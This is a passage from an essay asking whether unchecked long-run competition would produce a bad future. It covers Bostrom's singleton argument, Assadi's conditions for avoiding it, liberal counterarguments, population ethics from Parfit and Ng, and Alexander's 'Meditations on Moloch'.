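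Bostrom does not want to eliminate all non-eudaemonic agents. He would accept eudaemonic agents holding a smaller share of the world's resources if their total holdings grew, as could happen if robots without feelings made the whole economy richer.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value a eudaemonic life would keep paying for it themselves without a tax. Their more productive rivals might rob them, by force or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Their own values, or their children's, might change over the ages. And millions of people might want such a life to continue into the distant future but contribute nothing, because each knows that one person's contribution makes almost no difference.

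The tax also has to apply everywhere. A country that imposed it alone would produce less than it could, and selection would resume among countries. Suppose two powers start equal. One reinvests everything and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other gives up a tenth of that growth to protect its way of life. After a thousand years the first is about seven times as large as the second. The second might foresee this and drop its policy long before then. A singleton can accept slower growth because it has no rivals to outgrow it.

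Bostrom considers a general war for resources breaking out because nobody had set up a singleton. The war would probably not pit eudaemonic agents against everyone else. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting allies inspect their motives, some eudaemonic agents would end up on the winning side and be safe from then on. But the winning alliance would in effect be a singleton, and war would have been a wasteful and risky way to create it.

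His argument shows only what we would need if unguided evolution led somewhere terrible, and he says we have no strong reason to believe either that it would or that it wouldn't. He treats it as a separate question whether anyone should promote a singleton now.

### Assadi's three conditions

According to Assadi, any one of three conditions could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. None of these applied to most of the world when farming replaced hunting and gathering. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hardly anyone chose the result, but foragers gradually had to move, die or take up farming.

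A world government might form by consent or by conquest. Political units have grown from bands to cities to empires, and Assadi cites Hanson's suggestion that national elites may be merging into a single global elite that could become a kind of government. Conquest might follow if one country's growth suddenly accelerated. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and a similar change could raise a country's share from 15 percent to 95. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that did so for a million years would have lasted only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life.

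Assadi's example of coordination without a government is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who divided their waters into numbered spots in the 1970s. They drew lots for starting places, moved along one spot a day and policed the system themselves. Countries have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Larger bargains can fail even between rational parties, when the parties cannot prove how strong they are or commit to keeping their word. Two states might agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and could divide the disputed resources in that proportion. But the second has reason to fear that the first will demand more once the division has made it stronger. Money held in escrow or machines that both sides build to enforce the treaty might help.

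Assadi warns that the two sides might not be able to trust a machine they had built together. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear inspection software that looked trustworthy but could give false results. The winning program could count an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons that never existed.

Wealth might make agreement easier, because people who already have plenty gain less from taking more. This is a reason to reach agreements early. If incomes fall to subsistence first, any such effect will be gone when the parties most need it.

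Bostrom would count a world government or a permanent alliance as a singleton, so only defensive advantage adds to his argument. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering because for most of history no farming society had ships that could reach them. The expansion of space may one day isolate people just as well, since in tens of billions of years it will put groups of galaxies beyond one another's reach. Until defence became that strong, a group would have to compete as hard as everyone else and put off what it valued. Even then, selection would continue inside its borders. A nation that nobody could invade could still fill up with the descendants of its fastest-growing families, so it would need to control itself much as a singleton controls the world.

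### How sure would one have to be?

From the three conditions Assadi derives a minimum probability. If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who sets each of the three factors at one-half has to accept a probability of at least 12.5 percent. To get that minimum below 1 percent with equal factors, they would have to be about 79 percent sure that each condition holds, given that the earlier ones fail.

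Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future takes great confidence that at least one condition will hold. Given his assumption, he is right, because a minimum of 1 percent means being 99 percent sure that at least one will. But this is less demanding than it sounds, since being fairly confident of each of three conditions is enough, without being nearly certain of any.

The factors also depend on one another, which can help the optimist's case. Strong defences make world conquest harder, so the absence of a world government is some evidence that defenders have the advantage. But if technology makes deception easier than inspection, it will undermine both treaties and the voluntary formation of a world government.

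The assumption could be wrong, because competition might be too weak to shape the world even if all three conditions are absent. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which probably puts them at some disadvantage, yet competition has not forced them to stop. Assadi replies that technology has been changing too fast for selection to remove such practices, and that selection may have time to do so once change slows. If the three absences would lead to an evolutionary future only half the time, the probability falls from 12.5 percent to about 6. A 20 percent chance that humanity first dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI would lower it further, to 5. But a world government might exist and do nothing about competition, and that possibility would raise the probability above the minimum.

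None of these adjustments makes the possibility negligible for someone who starts from even odds. The remaining probability is of a future that almost nobody would have chosen, though it could still turn out well under Assadi's definition.

### What prevention would forbid

Carlsmith writes that to hold competition back, an authority might have to prohibit or limit the creation of agents with locust values, as well as space settlement, reproduction, economic growth, new technology and the build-up of military power. He compares such an authority to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The comparison fits because the authority would have to act against newcomers before they became strong, and so before most of them had done any harm.

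An authority that held back competition would also need great foresight. Selection operates on organizations and ideas as well as on people, and it would continue inside the authority. Officials who want power for some good purpose may come to want it for its own sake, and those who do may be more likely to rise.

Carlsmith warns that people who call for control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and then get another. That version could be totalitarian, or merely incompetent. It could enforce a single way of life, end exploration and learning, or behave like a guild that keeps newcomers out to protect its members.

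Advocates of prevention also worry about tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world state would be unusually stable, since nobody could point to a better life elsewhere. It could also stagnate without falling behind any rival. Caplan adds that "Avoid all change" is an easier rule for rulers to apply than one that requires them to recognize threatening changes. Assadi also mentions Hanson's suggestion that a government without competitors might decay, as firms and legal systems seem to.

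Trying to hold back competition may also be pointless. Fear of an evolutionary future makes most sense to people who think that competition shapes history more than decisions do. Assadi observes that if they are right, they should also doubt that their own decisions can prevent such a future. He thinks that encouraging coordination among many powers may be more promising than working for a world government.

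Carlsmith still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against locust values. He is optimistic that agreements can end many of the wasteful races, but not that they can restrain values of this kind.

### The case for markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib are less worried about competition. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions we have for the far future, even for a civilization spanning much of the reachable universe. They compare pessimists to Marx, who correctly saw that early industry pushed wages down and concentrated wealth. He predicted a crisis, but democracies responded with welfare states, and wages rose.

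They also argue that early owners of space resources need not dominate forever, since Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel and their companies no longer do. In their view, harm to outsiders usually happens because the people affected failed to strike a bargain, and AI should make bargains easier to negotiate, monitor and enforce. They expect voters to demand redistribution if machines push wages below what people can live on, because "voters do not want to starve". Enough redistribution would keep ordinary people as the economy's main customers, even if machines did the work.

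Goldstein and Salib also reject Carlsmith's assumption that a good future requires people who care about the good to have some power. They argue that markets make selfish people better off too. Their argument relies on the view that welfare is getting what one prefers, and they admit that it is weaker if welfare consists of particular goods such as pleasure, art or friendship.

Even on the preference view, the answer leaves out whether competition would select the right customers. Carlsmith points out that a market responds to demand in proportion to the money behind it. If unconscious agents held all the money, and one wanted staples and another wanted paper clips, they could trade with perfect efficiency, but most people would see nothing good in the result.

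Rapid copying raises the same problem for democracy, which Goldstein and Salib do discuss. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely serve a human, capping AIs' share of the vote, limiting AI reproduction, or requiring that each new AI's ideology differ randomly from its maker's. They think many of these rules belong in constitutions, where an ordinary majority cannot change them.

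Redistribution would also need a limit on copying, or it would run out of money like Bostrom's welfare programme for uploads. If a democracy limited copying on its own, a neighbour without the limit could outgrow it, just as with the country that taxed stripped-down minds on its own.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a loose federation in which large regions of space accept some basic constitutional rules. Bostrom would call this federation a mild singleton if its rules covered copying and no member could break them or leave. He and the liberals would then agree that a common authority is needed and disagree mainly about how much it should do.

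They do make a good case for counting the risks of control. In one of their examples, a small group of well-meaning people who seize power have a 20 percent chance of producing a future half as good as the best possible one, while liberal institutions are certain to produce one 45 percent as good. If failure yields nothing, seizing power is worth 10 percent on average, less than a quarter of the value of keeping liberal institutions. The figures are invented, and someone who expects competition to destroy everything of value would put liberal institutions far below 45 percent. But anyone who proposes to restrain competition should still account for the chance that the attempt fails.

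### A safeguard that has to last

Any form of prevention has to work for as long as the future lasts. If an order that restrains competition has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in each century, it has about a 37 percent chance of surviving for 10,000 years and almost no chance of surviving for a million.

Bostrom's solution is to keep reducing the risk of collapse. Settlers leaving for other stars would have a built-in desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, and one of those laws would require increasingly strict checks that their descendants share that desire. The singleton could postpone settlement until it knew how to do this. If the chance of collapse were 1 percent in the first century and halved every century after that, the order would have about a 98 percent chance of lasting forever. Assadi suggests that AI systems that do not age could preserve a civilization's values with error-correcting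 codes, and that they might be reset if their goals drifted.

Nobody knows whether the risk can be made to fall like that, and the same methods would preserve a tyranny equally well. Competition is therefore avoidable in principle, but nobody has described a reliable and safe way to avoid it. How much control is worth risking depends on how bad the competitive future would be, and in particular on whether a crowded world where everyone lives at subsistence would be bad at all.

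## Is a crowded world at subsistence a bad world?

The simplest form of premise 2 is that life at subsistence is bad for the people who live it. This conflates subsistence, the point where births balance deaths, with the neutral level, the level of welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

Two worlds can be equally Malthusian even if life at subsistence is good in one and bad in the other. Suppose that a life on 1 unit of consumption a year is neither good nor bad. If people start families only once they have 3 units, the population stops growing when consumption per person falls to 3, and everyone at subsistence has a good life. If they keep having children whenever they have more than 0.8 units, consumption per person falls to 0.8, and everyone has a bad life.

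Selection is a reason to worry about the second case. In the earlier example of the family with the old habits, subsistence fell towards the lowest income at which anyone was willing to raise enough children. Over a long enough period, willingness matters less to that level than physical need. Premise 2 then depends on whether the lowest income on which anyone can raise a replacement is also enough for a life worth living.

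### Caplan's good news

Hanson thinks life at subsistence is usually worth living, and called one post on the subject *Poor Folks Do Smile*. Caplan replied to his forecast of a subsistence future in *Good News About Subsistence*, a September 2009 post at Econlib. He accepted the forecast for flesh-and-blood people, though not for vivid simulations, and thought that future was much less bad than it sounded.

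Caplan's main point is that people at "subsistence" could still buy a great deal of fun with the money saved by having one child fewer. Children will eventually become so expensive that the average person can physically sustain only two, but by then art, science, entertainment and virtual reality may cost almost nothing. In his view, Hanson is really forecasting that our descendants will care much more about children than we do and spend their money accordingly.

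The definition of subsistence supports him up to a point. People who replace themselves must earn enough to raise children as well as stay alive. Suppose a couple earns 4 units, lives on 2 and spends 1 on each of two children. If they have only one child, they can each consume 50% more. Everyone at subsistence therefore has some slack, though most choose to spend it on children.

Uploads would have much less to spare. Copying one costs almost nothing, so an upload whose wage had fallen to its running costs would save nothing by not copying itself. Cheap entertainment would still help if the upload had free time.

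Caplan also suggests that parents who worry about falling wages should have fewer children and put the savings in a trust that holds land and capital, which gain value as population rises. Other families' descendants would outnumber theirs, but their line need not die out. One reader objected that a poor majority would eventually vote to share out the trust's wealth. So the plan depends on property rights lasting long after most people have stopped benefiting from them.

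Caplan and Hanson later came close to agreeing. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan restates Hanson's view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who argued that population growth makes people richer. Wages fall to subsistence for both humans and robots. Robots have only their wages, but humans stay rich because they also own land, capital and the robots themselves. Caplan adds that if robots have no mental states, they don't really consume their wages, and the future looks extremely bright for humans.

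If the robots do have mental states, the slogan is much less comforting, because it then describes a small rich minority among a vast number of poor but conscious workers. Whether that world is good depends mostly on what the workers' lives are like.

### What poor people report

Surveys of poor people today are the most direct evidence about life on very little. In Brookings' *Happiness* (2016), the economist Carol Graham describes a paradox of "happy peasants and frustrated achievers". Within countries around the world, poor people are less happy on average than wealthy people, yet very poor people often report being very happy, more so than people slightly better off and sometimes more than the very rich. She attributes this partly to people's ability to adapt to adversity and to differences in what they expect.

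Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) concludes from survey data that people living in poverty do not share some outsiders' romantic view of it. But someone can want badly to escape poverty and still have a life worth living.

Neither finding shows where the neutral level is. A survey that asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 can show that the rich give higher ratings than the poor, but no number on the scale marks where a life stops being worth living. Adaptation also makes the answers harder to interpret. A peasant who has adapted to hardship is better off for it if welfare is how people feel, but if welfare also requires health, knowledge or freedom, he may rate his life highly despite seriously lacking them.

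The surveys also leave out people who died too young to answer, which matters a great deal in a Malthusian world. Suppose two villages have the same land and the same income per head. In one, each woman has two children, and both grow up. In the other, each woman has six, and four die young. Both villages are at subsistence, and their adults might give identical answers.

### Animals under population pressure

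Most animals die young, and economists have tried to work out how this affects their welfare. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, Ng (1995) defined an animal's welfare as its enjoyment minus its suffering, added up over its life. He then asked whether conscious animals have good lives on the whole.

Ng's first argument was based on how many animals die young. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a brood, and a common scallop two million in a spawning. If the population is stable, each female leaves on average only one daughter who survives to breed. Nearly all the others starve or are killed by predators, most of them long before they could mate. Ng found it hard to believe that, in conscious species, such lives contain more enjoyment than suffering.

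In his example, each adult has ten offspring, of whom three survive to breed. A survivor has a lifetime welfare of 2, and one that dies early has a welfare of −1, so the ten together have a welfare of 6 − 7 = −1. The population and its net suffering both triple every generation. If each adult had five offspring and two survived, their combined welfare would be 4 − 3 = +1, and population growth would increase total welfare.

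Ng's second argument was a proof that suffering should exceed enjoyment. He assumed that evolution uses enjoyment to reward success in reproduction and suffering to punish failure, and that both feelings cost the body something, such as energy. Let E be the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds, S the suffering of one that fails, and n the number of failures for each success. The incentive to succeed is E + S, and its cost is C_E + nC_S, where C_E and C_S are the costs of producing the two feelings. To get the largest incentive for a given cost, evolution should settle where

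n × E′(C_E) = S′(C_S),

with E′ and S′ standing for the extra feeling that one more unit of cost would produce.

This means that when failure is common, evolution makes each failure less painful. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. Assuming that enjoyment and suffering are equally hard to produce, and that each extra unit of resources adds less feeling than the last, he concluded that total suffering, nS, must still exceed enjoyment, E. He called this conclusion the Buddhist Premise.

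Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that this last step was wrong. Suppose that the intensity of a feeling grows as some power of the resources it uses, and that two animals fail for every one that succeeds. If the power is 3/4, the successful animal's enjoyment is eight times the suffering of each unsuccessful animal, so total enjoyment is four times total suffering. If the power is 1/2, the two totals are equal. If it is 1/4, total suffering is about 1.6 times total enjoyment. Returns diminish in all three cases, as Ng's proof required, but total suffering exceeds total enjoyment only in the last.

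The corrected proof needs the stronger condition that returns still diminish after the function relating cost to feeling is squared. Groff and Ng know of no evidence on whether any animal meets this condition. They conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect more suffering than enjoyment in nature, or the reverse. In *How much do wild animals suffer?*, Groff stresses that the new paper does not show that enjoyment predominates.

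Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, because people's perception of light, length and other stimuli often follows one. Enjoyment then predominates if an animal's body can devote only a few resources to feeling, but suffering predominates if it can devote many. If more resources mean more intense experience, intensely conscious animals may have a worse balance of enjoyment and suffering. They offer this only as an illustration, partly because larger animals may need more resources for the same amount of feeling.

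The correction does not affect Ng's first argument, but that argument is a judgement about what short lives are like. It also does not affect another result, which matters more for crowded human futures. In the standard model of a single crowded species, the population grows at the rate r(1 − N/K), where N is its size, K is the number the environment can support, and r is how fast it would grow with unlimited room. Growth stops when N reaches K, whatever r is. Ng showed that the same holds in standard models of competing species, so lower birth rates could greatly raise welfare without reducing the number of animals alive once the population settles.

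If we also apply Ng's numbers to the two villages, a woman's children have a combined welfare of 4 where she has two and both survive, and 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0 where she has six and four die young. The villages are equally crowded and poor, so the whole difference comes from early deaths. A Malthusian world with few births and few deaths would therefore avoid much of what makes animal populations look miserable. But it would be hard to maintain without some enforcement because, as Ng points out, clutch sizes have probably evolved to leave as many surviving offspring as possible.

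### A model of a crowded world

Even if everyone's life is worth living, a crowded world might be worse than a less crowded one. To compare them, suppose a world has a fixed stock of resources R, shared equally. If each person consumes x, R/x people can live. Let each person's welfare be ln x, the natural logarithm of x. Welfare is then zero at x = 1, the neutral level, and negative below it, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

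Malthusian growth pushes x down to subsistence. The first row of the table puts subsistence a little below the neutral level, and the second puts it a little above. The other rows describe worlds that have somehow limited their populations.

| Consumption per head (x) | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Total with a critical level of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11R | −0.105 | −0.117R | −0.673R |
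| 1.2 | 0.83R | 0.182 | 0.152R | −0.265R |
| 2.72 | 0.37R | 1.000 | 0.368R | 0.184R |
| 4.48 | 0.22R | 1.500 | 0.335R | 0.223R |
| 24 | 0.04R | 3.178 | 0.132R | 0.112R |

On the total view, the best world is the one with the most total welfare. One more person consuming x units adds ln x to that total. The others give up those x units, each worth 1/x to them, so their combined welfare falls by 1. Adding people therefore improves the world as long as ln x is greater than 1, and total welfare reaches its maximum of 0.368R when x equals e, or about 2.72.

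With subsistence at x = 1.2, the Malthusian world has a total of 0.152R, or 41 percent of the maximum. On this view it is a good world that could have been much better. Most of the loss occurs because bringing people up to the neutral level takes five-sixths of all resources, compared with 37 percent at the optimum.

On the total view, the Malthusian world can even be better than a rich one. Hanson puts today's average income at about twenty times subsistence. If subsistence is 1.2 times the neutral level, today's average is 24 times that level, as in the last row. With the same resources, the crowded world has more total welfare, 0.152R against 0.132R. Caplan says that, as he understands Hanson, Hanson cares about total welfare and not welfare per head, which would explain why Hanson can make such a forecast without gloom.

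If subsistence is 0.9, the total is −0.117R, so an empty world would be better, and every planet such a civilization settled would make things worse.

These exact percentages depend on the logarithm. If welfare were √x − 1, the best level of consumption would be 4, and the world at 1.2 would have 32 percent of the maximum total welfare. The total would still be positive above the neutral level and negative below it.

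In the model, Caplan's rich owners also add little by living well. If R is a million, one owner has half of it, and everyone else lives at 1.2, the workers' total welfare is about 76,000 and the owner's is about 13. If the owner instead used his half to support people at 2.72 each, and kept their numbers from growing, the world's total welfare would rise from 21 to 71 percent of the maximum. On the total view, then, owners who keep a large surplus improve a Malthusian world mainly through what they do for others. The value-based account gives their choices the same importance.

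### Average welfare and critical levels

On the average view, a world is better the higher its average welfare, regardless of how many people live in it. The Malthusian world at 1.2 is therefore much worse than any of the roomier ones. In the model, this view has the odd result that the best world is one in which a single person consumes everything.

*Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) objects to the average view on similar grounds. If Norwegians were the best-off people in the world, the view could imply that it would be best if nobody else had children, since this would raise the average without making anyone's life better. The version Parfit criticizes averages over whole lives, including past ones, to avoid implying that it would be good if everyone but the best-off died.

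If nearly everyone who ever lives does so in a long Malthusian age, the average for all of history will be close to 0.182, however comfortable life was beforehand. The average view therefore best fits the feeling that Malthusian growth would spoil history, even if everyone living then were glad to be alive.

On the critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive amount, called the critical level. If that level is 0.5, each life adds ln x − 0.5 to the world's score. The world with consumption of 1.2 then scores −0.265R, although everyone in it has a life worth living. The score is positive only when consumption exceeds about 1.65, and it is highest at 4.48.

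This view implies that it can be better to create a smaller number of miserable people than a larger number whose lives are slightly good. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and many people find it worse than the result the view was meant to avoid. Suppose another world contains only 0.1R people, each in misery with a welfare of −1. Its score is −0.15R, which is better than the −0.265R of the larger world where lives are slightly good.

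### Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion

People use critical levels mainly to escape what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, if ten billion people all had an extremely high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though the lives in it were barely worth living. Each life adds a little value, and enough small additions exceed any fixed amount. Parfit imagines these lives as painless but drab, containing nothing but "muzak and potatoes".

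With fixed resources, the total view doesn't lead that far. In the model, total welfare is highest at x = 2.72, well above the neutral level. Parfit makes the same point in a note, where he says that it takes resources to bring each life up to the level where it is barely worth living. He thinks some people overlook this when they argue that, because resources do more good for those who have less, we would produce the most happiness by giving everything to people at that level.

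But he thinks the practical limit is no defence of the total view. If a view implies that a terrible outcome would be best, its supporters must regret that they can't bring it about. The limit also no longer applies if the larger population has more resources. A Malthusian world at 1.2 has more total welfare than the best possible world with R once it has about 2.4 times R. At 1.01 it would need about 37 times R, which a civilization spreading through space could find.

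Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion, because Parfit reaches it by another route. His "Mere Addition Paradox" compares three worlds, which some invented numbers make easier to follow:

- A has ten billion people with a welfare of 10.
- A+ has the same people, and ten billion others across an uncrossed ocean with a welfare of 5.
- B has twenty billion people with a welfare of 8.

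A+ seems no worse than A, because the extra people have lives well worth living and harm nobody. B seems better than A+, because the worse-off half gain 3 each while the better-off half lose only 2 each. If both judgments are right, B is not worse than A. But most people believe B is worse, so one of these three beliefs must be wrong.

A second argument makes the first step harder to reject. Parfit imagines a future where the original people are all better off than in A+ and humans have also settled thousands of planets where life is less good but still well worth living. It is hard to call this future worse. He then has the best-off group lose a little while an equally large poorer group gains much more, and repeats both kinds of step many times. Each step looks like an improvement, yet the series ends with a vast population whose lives are all barely worth living.

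Malthusian growth differs from these examples because, when resources are fixed, everyone else has to give up something to make room for newcomers, so the newcomers are not a mere addition. Someone who accepts Parfit's first step can therefore still oppose crowding on Earth. The step applies much better to settling new planets that nobody else was using. If settlers fill those planets until their own incomes fall to 1.2, they may make nobody on Earth worse off.

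Parfit's tentative solution appeals to the best things in life, such as the greatest art and the closest relationships. He imagines that one step in the series loses Mozart's music, the next Haydn's, and later ones Venice and Verona. A "perfectionist" can reject the loss of Mozart even if the people affected gain more than they lose. Parfit thinks this captures part of what troubles people about overpopulation, but he admits that the view sometimes seems crazy to him. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, and other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, so it is hard to see why no amount of the second best could make up for losing the best.

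Parfit says a vast, poor population would be less repugnant if it kept all the best things, even thinly spread. Caplan expects art, science and entertainment to be cheap in a world where children are the expensive item. A recording of Mozart costs almost nothing to copy, so a crowded world could keep it. Venice or an unspoilt coast would be much harder to share among so many people, and friendship takes time that people working to stay alive may not have. Whether a perfectionist should object to a Malthusian world therefore depends on which of these goods he has in mind.

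### Lives that would not otherwise exist

Some people reject adding up welfare across possible populations. On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. If a policy leads to a world at 1.2 instead of one at 2.72, the people living in the far future will mostly be different people. Those in the crowded world have lives worth living and would never have existed in the other, so the policy is not worse for any of them. It may still harm people already alive as their incomes fall.

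A stricter critic would say that this view removes the puzzle in an unsatisfying way. If creating happy people adds no value, then the existence of the roomy world at 2.72 adds no more value than the existence of the Malthusian one. No distant future, with or without competition, could then be good on account of the people in it.

Another challenge to the strict view is Parfit's example of adding a group of innocent people whose torturers prevent them from killing themselves. Everyone agrees that this makes the world worse. Many who like the person-affecting idea therefore accept an asymmetry, on which it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. In the model, they would value the world at 0.9 at −0.117R and the world at 1.2 at zero, so they would see Malthusian growth as bad or neutral, but never good.

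Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. The most extreme is negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering matters. Parfit observes that on this view it would be best if all life on Earth were painlessly destroyed, and he thinks anyone who finds that outcome very bad should reject the view. Milder versions give suffering extra weight.

On these views, the amount of suffering in each life matters, but ln x measures only the life's net welfare. Suppose a life at 1.2 contains 1 unit of enjoyment and 0.82 of suffering, for a net welfare of about 0.18. If suffering counts double, that life is worth −0.64, and a world full of such lives is very bad. Even if crowding made no one suffer more, the world at 1.2 would contain over twice as much suffering as the one at 2.72, because it has over twice as many people.

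But Parfit points out that a life can be barely worth living either because its ecstasies just make up for its agonies or because it is painless but dull, a life of muzak and potatoes. On the total view, these lives are equally good. A negative utilitarian would be appalled by a world of the first kind but wouldn't object to one of the second. People who fear Malthusian futures because of the suffering in them should therefore ask about hunger, illness and early death, which low consumption makes more likely but not inevitable.

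### How close is subsistence to neutral?

Consumption at 1.2 is only a third higher than at 0.9, but on the total view this difference separates a fairly good future from one worse than nothing. If these are the only two possibilities, the higher one must be at least 44 percent likely for the Malthusian future to have a positive expected value. At even odds, its expected value is about 5 percent of the maximum. We cannot yet estimate subsistence that precisely from surveys or evolutionary theory.

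Whether subsistence is above or below the neutral level matters less on the other views. With a critical level of 0.5, the Malthusian world is bad either way. On the average view, it is worse than any richer world. On the asymmetric person-affecting view, it is at best a matter of indifference. Of the views considered here, only the total view implies that a world at 1.2 is good simply because it contains so many lives slightly worth living, and even on that view a less crowded world would be better.

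Ng's account of why animals suffer gives a weak reason to expect lives under pressure to be near neutral. He asked why a starving animal should feel pain rather than just less pleasure than a well-fed one, since either would motivate it to eat. He answered that strong feelings take resources to produce and each increase in intensity adds less motivation, so using some pleasure and some pain usually takes fewer resources than using twice as much of either. If so, evolved creatures will feel both pleasure and pain, and the total could be positive or negative. The argument doesn't apply to minds whose makers can choose what they feel.

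## What would long competition leave in minds and societies?

The comparison between crowded and roomy worlds was about how much each inhabitant consumes, and it took the inhabitants themselves as given. Over a long enough period, competition could also change what they are like. People at subsistence may still love their children and tell jokes. But if the winners are creatures that have stopped doing such things, or that feel nothing at all, a larger income would not make their world much better. This possibility is the deeper form of premise 2, and Bostrom's paper describes two ways it might happen.

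### The mindless outsourcers

In the first story, Bostrom supposes that researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Uploads then rent one mental function after another from specialist suppliers. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads. Where several standards survive, some modules may specialize in translating between them. Uploads who keep all their faculties enjoy doing so, as people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient than rivals who outsource, and over time those rivals displace them.

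In this scenario, each upload keeps switching off small parts of itself to use fewer resources. Eventually it has switched off so much that nobody is left to benefit from the next cut, even though no upload ever decided to give up consciousness.

Bostrom takes the story seriously because human-type minds may be efficient only under the limits of human biology. A brain can't copy a skill into another brain or exchange thoughts with it at high speed, so each brain has to do many things for itself. Without those limits, the most productive unit might be a single module, a vast colony of modules, or something as complex as a human mind but with a very different design.

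Bostrom judges such a world by looking at how we treat complex things today. We usually value companies and states only for what they do for people, and we close a company that serves nobody without feeling that we have wronged it. We also don't think a surgeon harms anyone by removing a small piece of brain that causes epilepsy, if the rest then works better. Size and complexity don't matter in themselves, and neither does what something is made of. Bostrom would not mind machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered, but he objects to a world without any such beings.

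He also acknowledges that this might not happen. Mathematics, language and planning modules might have to fit one another so closely that standard parts never work well. The efficient unit would then stay about as complex as a human mind. Economists have long asked a similar question about firms, which keep some services in-house because finding, instructing and checking outsiders costs money. These costs might be much lower for uploads, but nobody knows how low. A colony of modules might also be conscious as a whole, even if none of its parts is.

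### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second story, people are still conscious but lose most of what humans enjoy for its own sake, such as humour, games, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy and friendship. Humans have these tastes because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and nothing guarantees that they always will help. In the far future, the fittest worker might be one who never stops doing dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom thinks such a world would be badly impoverished even though its workers were conscious.

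He does not say how the workers would feel. Selection for tireless workers would probably also favour workers who don't mind the work, since those who long to be elsewhere are harder to manage and may leave. The drudges might therefore be calm, or even absorbed in their work. Like the peasant who has adapted to hardship, they could have good lives if welfare depends only on how one feels, but poor ones if it depends on more than that. The story therefore gives much more reason to object to the loss of particular goods than to expect misery.

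### Could art survive as a signal?

One hope is that seemingly useless activities have a hidden use. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so it reliably shows peahens that he is healthy. Biologists call this a costly signal. Human art, wit and extravagance may work in a similar way, and nations have built huge road systems and landed people on the Moon partly for prestige. If future agents also need to prove their strength, play and perhaps consciousness might survive because they help agents do so.

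Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that expensive displays would persist. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads that reproduce by copying don't need mates. Second, better ways of proving one's qualities may appear. A professional lender relies more on bank statements than on an applicant's Rolex, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. Third, a signal must be hard to fake, but it can be easy for an honest agent to send. Suppose an agent spends 20 of its 100 units of income on a display that weaker agents can't afford, and an audit that proves the same thing costs 1. Agents that switch to audits have 19 more units to spend on growth.

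Bostrom's third reason is that many costly displays are worthless in themselves, so even if such displays persist, they may add little of value. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth. Gang violence can also be a display.

The second reason depends on audits that both sides can trust. Such audits are hard to achieve when one party has reason to cheat, as the rigged programs for inspecting warheads discussed earlier show. Displays could last wherever inspection stays unreliable. But this would protect singing only if it remained one of the best available proofs of strength, and for the second reason, agents would probably keep looking for a proof that uses fewer resources.

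### Alexander's general rule

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, turns stories like these into a general rule. Suppose people compete for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and those who refuse die out. Once everyone has made it, nobody is ahead, and everyone has lost what they gave up. The same happens with the next value, until competitors have traded away everything they can. Alexander names this process after Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

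His best-known example, which *Quote explainer* reproduces, is an island with room for ten thousand rats. When the island is full, some rats in each generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After a while no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct within a few generations.

Even a small advantage would be enough for the sect to take over. If it starts with 1 percent of the rats and leaves 2 percent more survivors per generation than the others, it reaches half the population after about 232 generations and 99 percent after about 464. By then almost all the rats have given up art, but the island still holds only ten thousand of them, and just as many starve as before.

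The rule applies only to values that put a competitor at a disadvantage and that it can drop while keeping what helps it compete. Markets often protect values because firms must please their customers and workers. *Moloch*, a post about Alexander's essay, quotes his example of how this protection can fail. A coffee plantation has to keep its coffee good, or people won't buy it. But suppose the growers discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill without their knowing why. Plantations can now sell coffee without fully satisfying their customers, and one that avoids the pesticide to protect them loses business.

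Alexander accepts that the world has not yet sacrificed everything to competition. He credits surplus resources, physical limits on what competitors can do to one another, the need to please people, and coordination. He expects only coordination to keep working as technology improves, and he hopes for a powerful "Gardener", a kind of singleton, that protects human values.

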